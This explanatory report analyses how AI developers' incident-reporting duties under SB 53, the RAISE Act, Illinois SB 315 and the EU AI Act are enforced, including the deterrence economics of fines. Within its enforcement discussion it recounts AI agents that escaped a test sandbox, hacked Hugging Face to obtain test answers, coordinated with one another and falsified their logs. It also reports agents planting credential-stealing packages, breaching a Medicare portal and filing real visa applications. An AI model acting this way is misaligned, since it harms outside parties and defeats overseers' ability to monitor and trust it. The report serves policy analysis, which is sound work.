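# Escalating enforcement of AI developers' safety-reporting duties: threatening sanctions and using them

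## What AI developers must report, and to whom

A safety-reporting duty legally requires an AI developer to tell an authority or the public about incidents, risk assessments or safety practices. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed such duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. To enforce these duties, an authority can advise, warn or fine a company, take it to court or, as the most severe measure, bar it from a market. Escalating enforcement means starting with mild measures and moving to harsher ones if the company still does not comply.

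AI developers' reporting duties are recent. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), compared what leading AI companies had made public and found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some companies had made looser promises. Anthropic had said it would notify the US government if a model needed protections above the second level of the company's own safety scale. Google DeepMind wrote only that it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Several companies also published reports on people who had misused their models, but they chose when and how to do so.

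California was the first US state to replace such promises with a statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois came third with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three state acts share most of their definitions, often word for word, while the EU's AI Act uses different ones.

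### Incidents, risk assessments and frameworks

Safety-reporting duties take three forms: reporting incidents, filing risk assessments, and publishing a safety framework and following it.

An incident report tells an authority that something has already gone wrong. All three states use the term critical safety incident and limit it to four cases:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
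- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Of the four reportable cases,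 only the one involving a deceptive model does not require injury or damage.

The EU's term, "serious incident", covers more than the three states' terms do. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the states don't require a report for the theft alone, but a company that follows the EU's code of practice has to report it within five days.

In California, New York and Illinois, the larger developers must send the state authority a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Internal use means use within the company, possibly before any customer has seen the model, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about it. A California developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to the new schedule.

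The framework is a public document in which a large developer describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its weights, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, among other subjects. The company is legally required to follow its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each new model comes with a shorter transparency report, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must keep the full text for five years.

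Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, every year from 2028, to check whether they have complied with the framework and disclosure rules. New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

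### Which developers the laws cover

The state acts classify companies by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, and large ones must also publish frameworks and file risk assessments.

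In all three states, the civil penalty for failing to report an incident also applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and be required to report an incident to the state, yet face no fine under the act for withholding the report.

The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower. The European Commission explains in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. It adds that this threshold is under review. The presumption does not depend on revenue. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

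The AI Act requires these providers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The specific deadlines come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements, although adherence is not conclusive proof. Companies that do not sign must still meet those requirements and show by other means that they do.

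### Deadlines, recipients and enforcers

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
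| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Risk assessments | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Model Report before market launch |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (one body), and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
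| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General; the emergency agency for registration | European Commission, through the AI Office |

When each deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves room for dispute over when a suspicion became a discovery. New York's 72 hours also begin once the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The National Law Review's guide to the New York act therefore warns companies not to assume that they can wait for an investigation to finish. A company may amend a first report that proves incomplete. In all three states the report is short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. On the forms that the states must provide, the company also says whether the event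 involved internal use.

Under the EU code, the deadline depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The count starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. Signatories must also report far more than the state forms require. The first report covers the chain of events, the victims and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of root causes within 60 days of the resolution. Signatories must also send the AI Office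 a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI explains in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

In California and New York, one body receives the reports and another goes to court. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. In New York, the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, as the radio station WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT must consider passing reports on to the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits. In Illinois, developers report directly to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency. In the EU, the AI Office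 both receives the reports and supervises developers.

A company with models in several places has to meet all of these deadlines. According to the trade publication The Paypers, two more state regimes start on the same day in January 2027, with different deadlines from California's. All three states offer a way to reduce the overlap in incident reporting. If a state designates a federal rule as substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. A breach of that rule then counts as a breach of the state act.

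### Why the duties are hard to enforce

An authority that suspects a company of hiding an incident needs evidence, but the company holds most of it, including logs, test results, internal messages and the accounts of staff who noticed something. Some other breaches are easy to detect. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website, and the receiving office knows when a quarterly summary is late. But incidents don't happen on a schedule, so an office that has received no incident report for a year cannot tell from its own files whether there was anything to report.

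Whether a developer must report depends largely on its own figures. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power went into a model, and a private company need not publish its revenue. New York and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to register, and the EU by requiring notification. California has no register, but its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and, in doing so, consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

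*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains why the European Commission wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. The Commission reasons that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and short-lived, and may have been overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident. If a company has kept poor records, an inspector who arrives months later may be unable to show that there was anything to report.

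Reporting can also get a developer into trouble. A developer that reports a deceptive model has to explain in writing why the event qualifies, which means stating that the model worked against the company's controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The same facts may suggest that the company did not follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which gives a company's reputation some protection. However, none of the three acts guarantees leniency to a company that reports, and all three allow officials to share reports with other parts of government.

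Not reporting an incident also carries risks, because it is itself a violation and employees or members of the public may come forward. The risks are smaller when the incident is easier to conceal. An attack that kills 50 people would be hard to hide, whereas perhaps only a few engineers would know about a model that deceived its developers and was stopped before it harmed anyone. Yet reports of incidents like the second would give an authority the earliest warning.

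### Sanctions, threats and deterrence

A driver who scrapes a parked car is in a similar position to an AI developer. In many countries the driver must leave a name and address or tell the police, even though often no one else saw the accident and reporting it will lead to a repair bill.

A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes for a breach, in this case a fine for driving off. For an AI developer it could also be a court order or the loss of permission to operate. A threat is a statement or standing rule that a sanction will follow if someone does not meet the duty. The traffic code contains one, and a police letter to a suspected driver would be a more direct one. Credibility is how strongly the threatened party expects the authority to carry out the sanction. That expectation can differ a good deal from the facts. A driver who thinks there are cameras on the street may leave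 a note even if there are none.

A fine can affect behaviour in two ways. Specific deterrence is its effect on the person fined, who may leave a note the next time they scrape a car. General deterrence is its effect on others who learn of it, such as neighbours who decide they would rather pay for a repair.

Unlike drivers, frontier AI developers are very few in number. If an authority fines one, the others will almost certainly hear of it, which favours general deterrence. But with so few developers, an authority may also go for years without a case in which to show that it will carry out its threats, and companies may come to doubt that it will.

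Imposing sanctions also burdens the authority. It has to gather proof and defend it in court, and the company may become less willing to share information that the law doesn't require. Threatening a sanction burdens the authority much less, as long as companies believe the threat. The authority therefore has to judge when a threat is enough to make a developer report and when it must impose the sanction.

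## Establishing that a report was due and is missing

A threat of sanctions works only if the authority can notice a missing report and prove that the law required it. For an incident report, the authority has to establish whether an event happened, whether it meets the legal definition, when the deadline began to run, and whether anything the company did file was complete and true. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Her committee was meeting to discuss a break-in by OpenAI's models that the company had disclosed three weeks earlier.

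### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to their test. They used stolen credentials and other means to get into its servers, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

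About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found a message board where they left notes for one another, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident.

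Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and described it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack with its own test. It announced the incident on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

So for a time even the developer did not know that it had an incident to report. This was not unusual. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, refers to agents that had worked to hack other companies "in some instances undetected for months". *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. When an authority has no report from a company, the reason may therefore also be that the company never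 looked for incidents.

### Whether the event met the definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the act's four reportable cases require harm that has already happened, and nobody had reported a death, an injury or damage on the scale of $1 billion.

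The fourth case, a model that deceives its developer, is closer to the facts. KQED describes the act as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the wording the California Legislature passed is narrower. It excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Agents that falsified their own logs arguably went beyond the test's purpose. Even so, the state would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI says a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence, and a prosecutor would find it no easier to prove in court.

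The act also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI points out that public data does not show whether the internal model exceeded that threshold. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power, so the same doubt is likely to come up again.

In the EU, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Lawyers still dispute whether it had to, for two reasons.

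The first is the kind of harm. Only certain harms make an incident serious under the AI Act, and LawAI considers only harm to property plausible here. Lawyers appear to read "property" to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines and its code of practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches, which the act's definition leaves out. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, but neither document binds the courts.

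The second reason is that the models were still in testing. The AI Act applies, broadly, to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the main model in the break-in never was. LawAI answers that a model need only have led to the incident "directly or indirectly". Once GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, its part in the attack could bring the whole incident under the act, including what the internal model did. Some lawyers go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement must wait for the launch. Neither argument clearly covers an incident involving only models that will stay internal. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the same question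 of coverage.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office, and suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why. If so, a company can read the law narrowly and stay silent without defying it, and an authority that wants to punish the silence must first establish what the law means.

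The next month an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hugging Face had caught its intruder itself and the public knew within days, whereas the Australian government didn't know for about three months. A stricter deadline in California would not have shortened that wait, because an intrusion that injures nobody falls outside the state's definition of a reportable incident, and developers must report to California's own authorities, not to the victim. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

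### When the deadline began to run

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If it had covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have been more than a month late or comfortably on time, depending on which discovery date a court accepted. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, two months before its announcement, which would put the deadline in mid-June at the latest. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, so the deadline would be 31 July if OpenAI should have recognised its own models in the description. Counting from OpenAI's announcement would make it 5 August.

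To choose between these dates, an authority needs to know who in the company saw what, and when. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not establish this in their outside inquiry into the break-in. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it remained an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

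A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. LawAI therefore recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. The authority could then act against a company with poor monitoring without proving that anyone had noticed a particular incident. New York's reasonable-belief test creates the same incentive, because it too depends on the company having learned something.

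### Whether the report was complete and true

An incomplete report can be harder to identify than a late one, because SB 53 requires so little information and makes amendments optional. LawAI notes that the act doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use have a similar weakness, because a developer must summarise only the assessments it makes and can therefore report less by assessing less.

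SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception matters more after the Hugging Face break-in, because if agents falsify their logs, a company can file an untrue report that it believes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that took it. Without both, an authority can't tell whether a company that filed a false report acted in good faith.

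Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, so anyone can check them against each other. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice done this and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

The first accusation came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods.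 It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Calvin read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

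The second accusation came in September and covered three releases: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. In May OpenAI had published a new framework to comply with SB 53. The framework committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, namely cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the safety documents for the three releases did not include these tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the older framework remained the foundation of its work and the newer one explained how its practices fitted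 particular legal requirements.

The September accusation looks easier to prove than the February one, which depended on what a sentence in the framework meant and whether a model had an ability that nobody could measure well. This time the Midas Project could point to tiers missing from a public document. Either OpenAI never assigned the tiers, which would violate its framework, or it assigned them and left them out of its reports, although SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments they make under their frameworks. OpenAI can still argue that its older assessments amounted to the same thing, but for loss of control it would have to show where the assessment is.

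The Attorney General has not publicly endorsed or rejected the accusations. In February a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### How an authority learns of an unreported incident

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted before the act took effect that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The prediction has been roughly right so far. GovAI observes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the AI firms themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting duties.

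Employees are best placed to know that a required report is missing. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows of a break-in that SB 53 doesn't require the company to report can't point to a violation on that basis, and would have to argue that the danger was catastrophic. The act's definition of an incident therefore also affects which employees are protected when they report one. In the EU, staff and contractors can write to the AI Office through a secure inbox that lets them answer follow-up questions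 without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

Victims have strong reasons to come forward but may not know who attacked them. The EU's channels also don't suit them well. The whistleblower inbox is for people with a professional connection to the provider. Through a second channel, downstream companies, which build products on someone else's model, can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, including incident reporting, but they must identify themselves and give a reasoned case. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover breaches of those duties. A hacked company that neither works with the developer nor builds on its models seems to have no form to fill in, though it could still write to the AI Office. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but its emergency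 office only has to review reports from developers.

Journalists and watchdogs catch some of the remaining cases. OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents hijacked a German website in May, but Reuters connected the company to the incident. Outside groups like the Midas Project are effective mainly where the law requires publication, because they can't easily check what stays inside the company.

An authority can also ask a company for information. The AI Office can send such a request, and a company that does not answer properly may face a fine. California's Department of Justice has general powers of investigation, but LawAI wants the emergency office to have its own power to compel records and testimony. Such demands work best once a tip or a news story has given the authority something specific to ask about. The AI Act also allows EU regulators to share what they receive with their American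 counterparts, so California could learn about an incident that no one had to report there.

Companies sometimes report incidents without any of this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model, unable to load a practice form during testing, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Anthropic told the government itself and disclosed the episode in October. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Voluntary reports are valuable, but an authority can't tell from them how many incidents other companies have kept to themselves. It needs larger fines to deter companies from hiding incidents when it is less likely to find them.

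### How much should be reportable

A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the present threshold, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office has to read every report it receives, and could miss a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. Companies had raised a different objection while the bill was before the legislature. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports OpenAI's warning that the state might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law notorious for long court battles over building projects. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". A high threshold partly answers that complaint, because a company then faces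 a penalty for not reporting only when the harm or danger was grave.

A developer therefore can't be fined for failing to report in any other case. OpenAI could have complied with California's reporting duty without telling the state anything about the Hugging Face attack. When the Attorney General sued the company in November, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also accused OpenAI of failing to give detailed information on dozens of the others, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The New York and Illinois reporting duties will have the same gap when they take effect.

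The threshold also fits poorly with the act's purpose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A year of break-ins that produced no mandatory reports contributes little to that evidence.

Most proposals for a wider duty include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents, but notes that "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report certain observable events whether or not harm follows, including theft of unreleased weights, a model's escape from its developer's controls, and an autonomous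 cyberattack. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they judged material to public safety or national security.

The listed events are the easier part of that proposal to enforce. An authority can prove that a model got out of a sandbox, but to punish a company for withholding something it considered material, the authority would have to prove what the company thought. The wider duty need not overwhelm the office if only the first notice is compulsory for every event and the more demanding work comes later. GovAI would reserve independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The office would also have only a handful of developers to read about, though each may run thousands of agents.

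OpenAI has since changed its position. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the break-in, the company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The requirement would probably not have covered the visa applications, which compromised no system, and a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to tell the state what they find.

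Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones. The resulting report, published on 18 November and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. But the legislature would have to amend SB 53 before developers had to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

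## Setting the size of the penalty

When the law requires a developer to report an incident, the company can weigh the harm it would suffer from reporting against the risk of staying silent. A fine gets the report filed if it makes silence the worse option for the company.

### Probability times size

The basic rule comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. The expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, deters them. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $1 million.

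An authority can therefore make up for a low chance of catching offenders with a high fine. Catching offenders takes inspectors, lawyers and courts, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society does best with very rare punishment and very high fines. But for American felonies such as robbery and car theft, the chance of conviction seemed to matter more than the severity of the sentence, which in Becker's model means that the offenders liked taking risks. An AI developer's managers may instead dislike risk, in which case a large, unlikely fine will deter them more than multiplying its size by its probability suggests.

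*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to a company that handles personal data in India. In its hypothetical example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year. A company that does not comply has a 15% chance of being punished for a breach, in which case it would pay the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and lose another 1 billion through damage to its reputation. The expected cost of breaking the law is therefore 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of obeying it. Complying would be cheaper unless the probability fell below 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches, not the size of the fine, limits compliance. This holds because the Indian fine is 25 times the cost of complying. For an AI developer in California, the fine may be much smaller than the cost of obeying the law.

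### A duty to report on oneself

In Becker's model, offenders are punished only if they are caught, but a reporting duty requires a company to come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extended the model to include self-reporting. An offender who reports is certain to pay a sanction, while one who stays silent pays a larger sanction with probability p. The offender reports only if the sanction for reporting is no higher than p times the larger one.

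The same reasoning gives the smallest fine that will make an AI developer report an incident. Let r be everything that reporting costs the company, including staff time, repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. If the company conceals the incident, the authority finds out with probability p, and the company then still bears r, plus a fine F for the concealment.

- Reporting costs r.
- Concealment costs p(r + F) on average.
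- The company reports if r ≤ p(r + F).
- Subtracting pr from both sides gives r(1 − p) ≤ pF.
- Dividing by p gives F ≥ r(1 − p)/p.

Suppose reporting costs $20 million. If the authority finds half of all hidden incidents, the fine must be at least $20 million. If it finds one in five, the fine must be at least $80 million, and if it finds one in twenty, $380 million. A fine of $1 million is enough only if the authority finds more than about 95% of hidden incidents.

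The probability p has to cover proof as well as detection. Kaplow and Shavell account for this by assuming the authority wrongly clears some offenders, which lowers the expected sanction for failing to report. If California learned of 40% of hidden incidents but could prove a breach in only half of those cases, p would be 20%. Disputes over what counts as an incident, like those that followed the Hugging Face break-in, make a breach harder to prove and so increase the fine the state needs.

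A company may also know that its own incident is harder to find than most. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some offenders stay silent even when penalties suit the average case. If a model deceives its developer and only a few engineers notice, the company might put p at 2%. The fine would then have to be $980 million, and no plausible fine will get every such incident reported.

Raising p is often easier than raising the fine. In the example, raising p from 20% to 50% does as much as raising the fine from $20 million to $80 million. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. One creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. The other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws could make hidden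 incidents easier to find if frontier developers hire such auditors and let them see internal logs.

### The amounts in the statutes

Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties under SB 53 of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework.

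New York's RAISE Act covers the same four breaches, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For failures to register, DIGIT can impose a penalty itself after a hearing, without going to court. The company owes $1,000 for each day its disclosure statement is unfiled or contains false information, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. The daily penalties for a year without registering would total $365,000.

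Both states had considered much larger amounts. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cut to $1 million among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The list also includes dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Both changes made hidden breaches harder to find, so they lowered the probability of a sanction as well. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and its legislature lowered them to bring the act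 closer to California's law.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer, so a company that hides an incident and then lies about it when formally asked gives the Commission two grounds for a fine.

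OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A fine of 3% of that annual figure would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The EU maximum would be lower for now, because it is based on the previous year's sales, which were smaller.

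The table applies the earlier formula to each maximum, again with the illustrative reporting cost of $20 million.

| Maximum fine for failing to report | Amount | Share of hidden incidents the authority must find and prove |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 95% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 95% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 87% |
| Earlier SB 53 bill; original RAISE Act, first violation | $10 million | 67% |
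| Original RAISE Act, later violations | $30 million | 40% |
| EU AI Act, if annual turnover is $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |

These percentages understate how many hidden incidents the authorities would need to find and prove, because they are calculated as if a court or the Commission would impose the maximum fine. SB 53 ties the amount to severity, so a hidden incident that injured nobody might bring a fine of much less than $1 million. On the other hand, a company caught hiding something may also lose the trust of customers and staff, which adds to the penalty. But even if that loss were worth $10 million, California would still need to find and prove about 65% of hidden incidents.

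Smaller frontier developers owe no such fine in California or New York. With F at zero, a company has a reason to report under the formula only if reporting costs nothing or discovery is certain. But the exemption protects young companies from a fine that could ruin them. In the EU, the €15 million alternative applies to smaller companies, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with annual turnover below €500 million.

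### Share of turnover, number of violations and days of delay

A fixed penalty deters companies less as they grow, because reporting probably costs a larger company more: it has more customers to lose and more money for a plaintiff to pursue. A penalty set as a share of turnover grows with the company without new legislation. It is crude, though, because two developers with equally dangerous models can have very different sales, and high sales do not make a hidden incident more serious.

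A fixed maximum penalty can still add up if a court counts many violations. In the discussion of *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter points out that SB 53 does not define "per violation" precisely, and that a company that pays the penalty can otherwise carry on as before. In a complaint of September 2026, The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of releasing three models without risk tiers for four dangers. If a court accepted the accusation, it could find one breach of the framework, three faulty releases or 12 missing tiers, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, $3 million or $12 million respectively. The act penalises the failure to report "an incident", so a developer that conceals one serious event has most likely committed only one violation.

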